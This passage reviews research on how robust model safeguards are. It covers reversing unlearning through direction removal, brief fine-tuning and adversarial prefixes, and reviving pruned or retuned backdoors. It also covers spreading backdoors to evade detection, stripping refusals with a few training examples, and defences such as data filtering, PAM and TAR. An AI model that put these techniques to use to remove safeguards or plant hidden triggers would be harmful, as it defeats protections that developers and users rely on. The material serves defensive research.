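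*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) shows that the first term has two parts: the distance from the average state to the target, and the scatter of the states around their average. Suppose two tokens have the one-number states 1 and 3, and the target is 10. The squared distances to the target are 81 and 49, which average 65. The gap between the average state and the target contributes 64, and the scatter contributes 1. Training reduces both parts, so in the ideal case all hazardous text ends up at a single point and later layers have no information to distinguish one question from another. A result in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) is consistent with this: after RMU, a small Gemma model chose option A for 62% of questions, compared with 25% before.

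The second term preserves general ability by holding the activity at the chosen layer steady on ordinary text. The weights in later layers don't change, so if an ordinary sentence produces the same activity at the chosen layer as before, the later layers compute the same output.

Li and colleagues updated only the chosen layer and the two before it because this was sufficient and saved enough memory to apply RMU to a model with 34 billion parameters. RMU was therefore concentrated to save memory, so it is not evidence that pressure to preserve quality makes a safeguard concentrated.

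The method also doesn't fully protect general ability near the forbidden subject. The early version preserved the model's knowledge of college biology but removed much of its introductory virology, and it did similar damage to basic computer security. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that methods of this family can make a model misbehave when an otherwise harmless question contains a single token from the forget set.

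The first tests suggested that the unlearning was robust. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned model's internal activity, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. In a small trial, an automated search for wording that would extract an answer succeeded within 50 steps on the original model but had not succeeded after 2,500 steps on the unlearned one. They concluded that the method did not merely hide the knowledge.

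### Undoing the change where it was made

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested that conclusion under harder conditions, where attackers have the weights. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model with 32 layers. One was a public copy treated with RMU, and they trained the other two with methods that act across the network. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes hazardous answers less likely than they were in the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which represented ordinary safety training, taught the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer.

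For each layer, they estimated the average change unlearning had made to the model's activity on hazardous questions. They then removed the direction of that change, much as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal. The table shows the share of biology questions each version answered correctly.

| | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| After unlearning | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
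| Change undone at a single layer | 56.7% | at most about 38% | at most about 38% |
| Change undone at every layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

Undoing RMU's change at the three edited layers restored the whole score. Undoing it at just the last of the three brought back 78% of the lost points. For NPO and DPO, undoing the change at the best single layer brought back only about a quarter.

RMU also did the least damage to general knowledge of the three methods, both when it was applied and when it was undone. It lowered the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%, while NPO lowered it by six points and DPO by more than eight. Undoing RMU at every layer left the MMLU score at 57.3%, but the same attack lowered the NPO model's score by another 6.5 points and the DPO model's by another three. One would expect this pattern if a concentrated safeguard that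 does little damage to general knowledge is easy to find and remove.

This is probably the closest to a controlled comparison, since the original model, the test and the attack were the same. But the methods differ in more than the number of layers. RMU pushes the model's activations on all hazardous text towards one fixed vector, so removing one direction almost exactly reverses the training. NPO and DPO specify only what the model should write, and much of their effect survived even when Łucki and colleagues removed a direction at every layer. RMU might be just as easy to undo if it pushed towards a fixed vector in all 32 layers. A cleaner experiment would apply RMU to three, ten or thirty layers and attack each version in the same way.

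RMU's greater weakness also depends on having the original model for comparison. When Łucki and colleagues estimated the directions from the unlearned models alone, the best scores were 54.6% for RMU, 49.4% for NPO and 56.1% for DPO, so RMU was no longer the easiest to undo. But an attacker will often have the original model, as with Zephyr-7B, which is public.

Counting weights gives another measure of concentration. Łucki and colleagues looked for weights that helped suppress the knowledge and did little else, and found 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model, 2.0% in the NPO model and 2.4% in the DPO model. Removing them raised the scores to 54.0%, 40.4% and 50.4% respectively. RMU again had the smallest share and the largest recovery. But NPO and DPO had similar shares and recovered very different amounts, so the share alone isn't enough to predict how robust a method is.

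### Ten harmless examples

The fine-tuning result is harder to explain by location. Łucki and colleagues briefly trained each model on ten texts from the biology retain set, which excludes the hazardous material by design. They also tried five texts from the forget set.

| Biology score | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After training on 10 harmless texts | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
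| After training on 5 texts from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

Training on the ten harmless texts lowered MMLU scores by less than two points. With 1,000 harmless texts, all three models recovered fully.

RMU still failed fastest, but by a much smaller margin than when the attack targeted single layers. For NPO and DPO, training on ten harmless texts recovered more than undoing the average change at every layer did, and it doesn't require knowing where the safeguard is. Spreading unlearning across the network therefore gave real protection against an attack at one location, but only modest protection against an attack that ignores location.

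Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) report the same kind of recovery in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* They found that a small, only loosely related set of texts, such as public medical articles, can lead an unlearned model to produce harmful content again. A company that adapts an unlearned model to its own documents could presumably undo the unlearning by accident.

### A filter over intact knowledge

Ten texts with none of the hazardous material in them can't have taught the models hundreds of facts about it. The simplest explanation is that the facts were still in the weights but something was blocking access to them.

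Attacks that don't change the weights support this more directly. Removing a direction changes only the model's activity while it runs, and an average direction cannot contain the answers to individual questions. Łucki and colleagues also used an automated search to find text that disables the unlearning when placed before a question. This text raised the scores to 53.9% for RMU, 46.0% for NPO and 49.0% for DPO. They conclude that this kind of unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, as safety training does.

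In RMU, the edited layers seem to detect a hazardous subject and then overwrite the model's activity for the rest of the prompt. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, describe this as flooding the residual stream with "junk". When they removed the junk, the model became mostly coherent on hazardous subjects again and recovered a significant part of its knowledge, but not all. They inferred that RMU also has a deeper effect that keeps some knowledge inaccessible.

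The deeper effect may be smaller than it looked. In experiments by Łucki and colleagues, removing a single direction throughout the network raised RMU's score to 54.2%, while removing a separate direction at each layer raised it to 64.7%, slightly above the original. At least on this test, the more precise removal restored what the cruder one had left inaccessible.

A filter of this kind would explain why one suspicious word can spoil the answer to a harmless question. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* compares such words to the triggers of a backdoor. The filter would also explain the encouraging early tests, because a classifier that reads the activity after the overwriting will find little, whatever the weights contain. Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers directly from the activity at each layer, and their best results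 were 31.8% for RMU, 38.6% for NPO and 48.2% for DPO. The knowledge was hardest to read under RMU, yet RMU was the easiest to reverse by fine-tuning, so an evaluator who relied on inspection alone would have ranked the three methods in the wrong order.

The filter is usually not a refusal mechanism. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined six models unlearned by different methods and extracted a clean refusal direction from only one.

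Not every recovered score should be taken at face value. Feng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests put substantial new information into the model, so researchers may mistake learning for remembering. This objection is serious for tests that train on much of the hazardous material, much weaker for those that train on ten harmless texts, and hardly applies to attacks that don't change the weights. A recovered score can also overstate what an attacker gets. Some of the prefixes that Łucki and colleagues found let the RMU model hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that recovered the highest scores did not always restore its ability to converse.

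NPO held up better than RMU and DPO in most of these tests. Łucki and colleagues see signs that NPO removes knowledge more deeply, though it also reduced general knowledge more than RMU did.

### Directions that relearning restores slowly

One response is to keep the general approach but apply the unlearning along different directions. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a model's activity varies much more along some directions than others. They find the direction with the most variation, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first few directions, called the dominant components, account for most of the variation, and the many others are called minor components.

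In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and further training on related text often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change in the minor components. Using a simplified linear model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of a change that an attacker recovers after T steps as approximately

1 − exp(−kσ²T),

where σ² is the variance of activity along the component and k is a constant. If kσ²T is 3 for a dominant component, the attacker has recovered 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is 0.03 and the recovery is about 3%. Reaching 95% there would take a hundred times as many steps.

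The same analysis suggests that unlearning concentrates on the dominant components because the expected squared change along each component is roughly proportional to its variance. This derivation doesn't involve the term that protects ordinary text, so the concentration would arise even without any attempt to preserve the model's quality.

Minor component unlearning removes the average direction and the leading dominant components from the activity before calculating the unlearning term, so the unlearning acts mainly on minor components. Attackers use the same subtraction to remove a refusal direction, but here the developer uses it during training. The method changes the kind of direction that carries the unlearning but leaves the number of layers the same.

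Xiao and colleagues split each forget set into two parts that shared as little information as possible. They unlearned both parts, let an attacker train on the larger one, and tested the model on the smaller one. This partly answers the objection about new information, since the attacker never trains on the tested facts. They combined their method with CIR, an existing technique that filters dominant components out of the weight updates, and tried it with RMU and with MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking pushes the output of a layer's neurons towards a right angle with its original output.

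| Method | MMLU | Biology score after unlearning | Biology score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 64.0% | |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU, minor components | 46.5% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| RMU with CIR | 63.7% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| RMU with CIR, minor components | 63.5% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor components | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

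Added to RMU alone, the method made a difference of about one point. It helped more in combination with CIR, lowering the score after the attack by eight points for RMU and by three for MLP Breaking, at almost no cost in general knowledge. (RMU by itself cost nearly 20 points of MMLU here and only one in the public Zephyr model, so its side effects evidently depend a great deal on the model and the training.)

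Which directions are removed seems to matter. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones, the score after the attack was 29.7%, no better than without the method. On the cybersecurity questions, the scores were 31.6% with the dominant directions removed and 37.6% with random ones removed. The method also held up against an attacker who had the original model and trained the unlearned model to imitate the original's internal activity. The biology score then reached 28.0%, compared with 31.8% for MLP Breaking with CIR alone.

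Minor components were not always the best addition. On the cybersecurity questions, MLP Breaking with CIR did better with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose performance changes little when they are disturbed. The score after the attack was 28.5% with sharpness-aware minimisation and 31.6% with minor components (lower is better). On the biology questions, minor components did better. Xiao and colleagues leave to later work the question of whether their models resist prompt-only attacks, which had succeeded against earlier unlearning methods.

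### Leaving the text out of training

Developers can leave hazardous knowledge out of a model's training data instead of hiding it afterwards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. A model trained without those documents contains no added mechanism for an attacker to find.

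Their filter first looks for terms from a list. More than 90% of documents contain too few of them to need further checks. A small language model can then classify the rest, to avoid discarding ordinary biology articles. The strictest version skipped this second step and discarded every flagged document, 8.4% of the main training data. Another version used the second step only in the final phase of training, which reduced the share discarded in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. To keep the total amount of training the same, the researchers repeated some of the remaining text.

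The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge and reasoning. On biological threats, they scored at chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, where models trained with circuit breakers scored lower.

The largest difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues tampered with the models. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats unchanged, but it quickly disabled circuit breakers. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training withstood. If unlearning had thoroughly erased knowledge, fine-tuning unlearned models on harmless text should not have restored it.

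O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run several thousand. They expect that obtaining good training data would be harder. The WMDP questions and texts, which are deliberately mild stand-ins for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering takes less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, so it adds little for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. Using it on a finished model would mean retraining from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that discarding so much text could affect the model in ways that standard tests miss. Their models had modest abilities, with about 50% accuracy on the WMDP biology questions without filtering, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to much more capable models.

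A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in front of each question, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model prevented this and made it more resistant to disturbances of its internal activity. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Training filtered models on false information about biological threats didn't help, and often raised their scores.

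Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained without toxic and other harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, while a model can be rude or willing to help with a crime without learning anything so specific. A developer who wants a model to refuse to help with crimes therefore still has to add a safeguard after training.

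## Repairs that remove a backdoor from a trained model

Someone has to plant a backdoor, whereas hazardous knowledge enters a model with the rest of its training text. An attacker can plant one in an image classifier by adding a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner, to some of the training pictures and labelling those pictures "aeroplane". The trained network classifies ordinary pictures correctly but labels almost anything with the patch an aeroplane. In one test in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) poisoned 5% of the training pictures. The backdoors then worked 99% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures was 94.6%, compared with 95.1% for a network with no backdoor.

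A company that gets a network from someone else usually can't train a new one, so it has to repair the one it has. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides repairs into two families, pruning and retuning. Pruning deletes the neurons that seem responsible for the backdoor. Some pruning methods pick neurons that stay inactive on ordinary pictures, while adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) disturbs the neurons' weights to see which ones bring out the backdoor. Retuning continues to train the whole network, usually on clean data. One retuning method, feature shift tuning (FST), also pushes the network's internal features away from what they were. Most repairs in both families need clean examples, which *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) describes as a serious practical limitation.

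Pruning is the more concentrated repair because it changes only the selected neurons. It can also take less compute, since the rest of the network isn't retrained, and one method needs no data because it chooses the neurons from the weights alone. Neither kind of repair has to reduce quality much. In the test above, accuracy was 93.7% after ANP and 94.0% after FST. If concentration makes a repair fragile, the pruned network should be easier to corrupt again than the fine-tuned one.

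### Bringing the backdoor back

Min and colleagues took repaired classifiers and trained them briefly on a small set of pictures. Nearly all the pictures were clean, but a few were poisoned, fewer than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor. They used three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with 10, 100 and 200 classes), three standard network designs (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161) and four kinds of backdoor.

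The researchers used two controls. One was a network that had never had a backdoor, which shows how much a network can learn from so few poisoned pictures. The other was a backdoored network that they had retuned on pictures with the true trigger and the correct labels. A real defender can rarely do this, because the trigger is secret.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over the four backdoors.

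| Network | Attack success after repair | Attack success after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Pruned (ANP) | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Retuned on clean data (FST) | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Retuned with reconstructed triggers (BTI-DBF) | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Retuned with the true trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |

Two other retuning methods ended at 87% and 98%. Across all the main tests, the backdoor returned to about 85% on average after FST. The average for ANP covers only CIFAR-10, where the backdoor returned to about 82% after ANP and about 87% after FST.

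The confined repair and the network-wide repair therefore failed in much the same way. In a further test with only 1% of the training pictures poisoned, the confined repair held up better. The three backdoors returned to 45% on average after ANP, the confined repair, and to 90% after FST, the network-wide one. One of the three hardly returned at all after ANP.

Concentration doesn't explain these failures. Retuning with the true trigger changes the whole network, just as FST does, yet it survived the brief retraining. It differed in its training examples, which were the only ones to pair the actual trigger with the right answer. But the experiment provides little evidence about an attacker who looks for the repair and tries to reverse it, because the brief retraining made no use of the repair's location.

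Attackers can also use the surviving backdoor without changing any weights. Min and colleagues found small changes to the triggered pictures that raised the success rate on repaired networks by 66 percentage points on average but had little effect on clean networks. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) also reports dormant backdoors in repaired models. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the retraining test on ANP and two newer repairs, and the success rate rose above 80% in most cases.

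### Too close to the backdoored network

To find out why the true trigger made such a difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of the backdoored one:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁,

where W₀ is the backdoored network and W₁ the repaired one. At t = 0.4, for example, every weight is 60% of its backdoored value plus 40% of its repaired value. Varying t traces a straight path between the two networks. All along this path the mixtures classify ordinary pictures about as well as the networks at either end, so nothing in the ordinary task keeps a repaired network from drifting back.

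For most repairs, the trigger's success rate had already passed 20% when the backdoored network made up a little more than half of the mixture. After retuning with the true trigger, the rate stayed low until the backdoored network made up more than 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop too early, when the trigger no longer works but the backdoored network is still close by.

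Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), makes the repair go further. At each training step it does the following:

1. Move a fixed distance ρ from the current weights W back towards the backdoored weights W₀.
2. Measure the errors of the network at that point, on clean pictures and on pictures with a reconstructed trigger and the correct label.
3. Apply the resulting correction to W.

In symbols, PAM minimises

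E[L(W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖)],

where L(·) is the classification error at the given weights and E is an average over the pictures. Suppose that the trigger stops working 2 units away from the backdoored network. An ordinary repair can stop there. With ρ = 0.5, PAM has to continue to 2.5, because the network half a unit closer must be safe too.

After the brief retraining, the backdoor's average success rate in PAM's networks was between 3.7% and 5.0% in the main CIFAR-10 tests, 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. The repair lowered accuracy by about two points in most of the CIFAR-10 tests and by nearly five on Tiny-ImageNet. Changing ρ for one of the backdoors gave the following results.

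| Distance ρ | Accuracy after repair | Attack success after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 0.3% |

This is better evidence for the explanation than the mixing experiment, because the researchers deliberately changed the distance and the backdoor became harder to revive. It also suggests that preserving accuracy can make a repair fragile without making it concentrated. A developer who insists on keeping the last two points of accuracy gets a repair that stays closer to the backdoored network.

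PAM depends on how well the defender can reconstruct the trigger. The first table shows that reconstructed triggers alone were not enough. Zhu and colleagues argue that PAM is less effective when the backdoor's features are entangled with those of the ordinary task. They propose a repair that generates its training examples differently, and report that the success rate stays low after retraining. Min and colleagues also used different values of ρ for different backdoors on CIFAR-10, which a defender who doesn't know the backdoor couldn't do. They suggest choosing ρ so that accuracy stays above a set threshold.

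### Removing a few directions

Newer repairs target directions instead of neurons. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the weight changes from poisoned and clean fine-tuning in models that answer questions about pictures. Most of the main directions of change were less than 30° apart, but typically one direction in the poisoned update was more than 70° from any direction in the clean update.

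Removing the odd direction stopped the backdoor. Keeping it and discarding the rest of the update also mostly stopped the backdoor, so the backdoor also depends on directions that serve the ordinary task. Pruning and clean retuning left at least 93% of the update's energy (its squared size) along the odd directions. In picture-description tests on the model LLaVA-1.5, five of six backdoors still worked more than 80% of the time after clean retuning. Yang and colleagues' method, OrthoPurify, reduced the success rate of all six to zero using 64 clean examples, and the descriptions remained about as good or improved. This very narrow repair did better than retuning the whole component because it removed the part that the backdoor depended on.

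A narrow repair can still cause damage if the backdoor overlaps with something useful in the model. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) found that a single direction in a language model's activity largely captures a backdoor, and that this direction overlaps considerably with those that represent refusal. Removing the backdoor direction made the model answer harmful requests more often.

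A two-number example shows the problem and their solution. Let the backdoor direction be b = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that the first number carries refusal. A layer produces the output (2, 1), whose position along b is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2b gives (0.8, −0.6), which removes the backdoor but cuts refusal from 2 to 0.8. Kim and colleagues instead subtract along u, the part of b that has no refusal in it, which here is (0, 0.8). They subtract enough to bring the position along b to zero:

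(2, 1) − (2 / 0.64) × (0, 0.8) = (2, −1.5).

The position along b is now 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, and the position along the refusal direction is still 2. In the experiments, this method, NEEDLE, protected four refusal directions and had the lowest average attack success rate of the repairs compared. It requires the defender to have already identified the trigger.

### Language models relearn too

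In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) tested repairs of this kind with a retraining test like that of Min and colleagues. They repaired adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people download to specialise a language model. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, a poisoned adapter responded to 60% of the test triggers, and removing one direction from each part of the adapter reduced this to zero. They then trained the repaired model on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the backdoor worked every time, while the same training had no effect on the original model without an adapter. Two pruning methods did equally badly.

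They then removed more directions, one per round, from both the input and output sides of the adapter.

| Directions removed | Trigger's remaining effect on the adapter | Attack success after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 28% | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 23% | 42% | 100% |
| 5 | 17% | 8% | 100% |
| 6 | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| Original model, no adapter | | 0% | 100% |

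Here a broader repair was more robust because it removed more of the backdoor. But even the original model learned the backdoor by the second pass, so a repair that only removes things is unlikely to resist relearning for longer than that. A fair test of a repair measures how much faster the repaired model learns the backdoor than a clean model does, which is why the never-backdoored network in the earlier experiment matters.

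The size of the weights matters less than their direction. When Fu and Gao scrambled the directions in the poisoned adapter but kept its overall size, the backdoor had no head start. This fits Min and colleagues' account, in which a repair has to move away from the backdoored network along a particular path.

Fu and Gao tried to do better than a clean model by filling the space left by the six removed directions with directions from a harmless adapter. In a test with 50 new prompts, the backdoor worked 43% of the time after two passes, about the same as for an adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples. In a smaller test, it worked 100% of the time again after the third pass.

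A version of NEEDLE that protects the adapter's ordinary behaviour left 34% of the triggers working in a test of 1,000 prompts, even before retraining. An adapter has room for so few directions that the backdoor and the ordinary task share much of the same space, so protecting the ordinary task also protects the backdoor.

### When the defender does the searching

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants to hide it from the defender, but here too, a compact mechanism is easier to find. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detection method, estimates the smallest change to a picture that would make the network choose each class. If most classes need changes to a hundred pixels and one class needs only nine, the small change is probably a trigger. Other methods look for unusually sensitive neurons.

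Xu and colleagues tested 12 published backdoors against 17 defences. Many of them were designed to be invisible in the pictures or in the network's internal features, but they still relied on a few prominent neurons, and defences that examine the weights could deal with them. The researchers then built a backdoor that involves neurons throughout the network, and it resisted pruning, retuning and detection better than the other 12. Spreading out most of the common backdoors in the same way made them more resistant too, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one unusual trigger.

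Detectors can adapt to some extent. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, had already found that the best methods for reconstructing triggers relied too much on prominent features, and improved detection by perturbing the neurons' weights. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes methods that compare activity across several layers to detect traces too faint to find in any one layer. Hiding a backdoor can also weaken it. Yang and colleagues simulated an attacker who trained the backdoor to stay close to the directions of a clean update. Under mild pressure, the backdoor worked, but a stricter version of OrthoPurify removed it. Under stronger pressure, it hardly worked even without a defence.

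A backdoor can also become dispersed without anyone intending it. Removing one direction eliminated the backdoor in six of the seven model configurations that Fu and Gao tested. In the seventh, Spark-X2.6-4B, the original trigger still worked every time. The backdoor was spread over all eight of the adapter's directions, and Fu and Gao had to shrink the whole adapter to 30% of its strength to stop it.

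Even a compact backdoor is harder to find in a large model. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme on hidden backdoors for several years. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in the programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that statistical checks of the weights are fast and work best on small models, but that a backdoor's traces are too faint to stand out in large ones. Reconstructing the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, though it takes much more computing. They consider large language models an unsolved problem because they have so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

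Microsoft has since published a scanner that searches language models for poisoned training examples they have memorised. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code, but it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. A trigger like this covers a wide range of inputs, so it can be hard to reconstruct even if the backdoor occupies very little of the network.

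Finding where a model detects a trigger doesn't always show where to intervene. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with one and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when the input contains a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Disabling features in the residual stream could prevent it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved even for backdoors that defenders have found, because a repaired model may keep undetected weaknesses.

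## Attacks that need no location, and safeguards that can be located but not reached

Brief retraining brought back backdoors that had been removed, without using the location of the repair. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals without using their location, even if the person running it doesn't want to remove them. But customers may know exactly where a filter is on a company's servers and still be unable to change it. Both cases test the claim that finding a safeguard is what makes it possible to remove.

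### Losing refusals by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, whose weights are public, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosts. They could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo only by uploading examples to OpenAI's service, so they never saw its weights. They sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 rated the answers. The table shows how many answers got the worst possible rating.

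| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset had its own system prompt. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20, and training Llama on ten examples took only five weight updates.

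Qi and colleagues infer that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. How quickly those changes can be removed is weak evidence for this. Models are trained to refuse harmful requests of every kind, so a few examples of compliance could generalise widely, regardless of how many weights produce refusals.

### How training does the searching

During fine-tuning, the program calculates how much the model's error on each training example would change if each weight rose slightly. It then uses these numbers, called the gradient, to adjust every weight a little so that the error falls. If the example shows a helpful answer to a harmful request, the weights that contribute most to a refusal tend to have large gradients, so they change a lot. The attacker never has to look at these numbers. Xie and colleagues used a similar calculation to rank the neurons that refusal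 depends on, so fine-tuning in effect searches for the safeguard at every step.

A simplified example shows whether concentration makes this faster. Suppose a model refuses as long as a score R = Σ gᵢwᵢ is above zero, where wᵢ is a weight and gᵢ is how strongly the score responds to it. A training step of size η changes each weight by −ηgᵢ, so R falls by η Σ gᵢ². The table compares three safeguards that all start with R = 10, for η = 0.01.

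| What carries the refusal | Share of R lost if one weight is deleted | Fall in R per step | Steps until R is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 weight of 1, with g = 10 | 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 100 weights of 0.1, with g = 1 | 1% | 1 | 10 |
| 100 weights of 1, with g = 0.1 | 1% | 0.01 | 1,000 |

Spreading the refusal over 100 weights protects it from the deletion of any one of them. But it slows fine-tuning only if the score also becomes less sensitive to the weights. Many training programs, including the one Qi and colleagues used for Llama, rescale the updates so that weights with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones. With that rescaling, the safeguard in the middle row of this example would disappear ten times as fast as the other two.

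*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the efficiency of harmful fine-tuning to the localised, low-dimensional structure of current safety training. The evidence supports this for tokens, since protecting the first five tokens of the answer stopped most of the damage and training models to recover from harmful openings reduced it. But freezing the most important safety weights hardly helped, so the evidence doesn't support the same explanation for weights. According to *Fool's Gold*, adaptive fine-tuning reorganises the geometry of refusal rather than removing it, so a model can stop refusing while keeping much of the structure that researchers associate with refusal.

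### Rehearsing the attack

Since fine-tuning finds the safeguard by itself, some developers have tried to make the search fail instead of hiding what it looks for. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, propose tampering attack resistance (TAR), which simulates fine-tuning attacks while the developer is still training the model. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and minimises

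λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for an average over different attacks. L_TR is high if the attacked model is harmful. L_retain is high if the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text or if its internal activity on that text changes.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to raise the attacker's training error, the model resisted only the first few steps of the simulated attack. When they instead maximised the entropy of the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text, which makes the model uncertain about every next token, the simulated attacker failed at every stage.

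They tested TAR against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, using the hazardous-knowledge questions from the work on unlearning. Guessing gives about 25% accuracy on these questions. The last column shows accuracy on other subjects.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
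| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR was far more robust than RMU but lowered scores on other knowledge by an average of 10.6 points. It was less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten.

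Booster, which Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, designed for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, simulates only a single harmful step. It minimises

f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)],

where f is the model's error on examples of refusal, h is its error on examples of harmful answers, and α is the length of the simulated step. The bracket measures how much the model would learn from that step. If h would fall from 2.0 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.5λ, and if it would fall only to 1.9, the penalty is 0.1λ. Huang and colleagues note that the backdoor repair by Min and colleagues, which takes a step back towards the backdoored network, uses a similar term.

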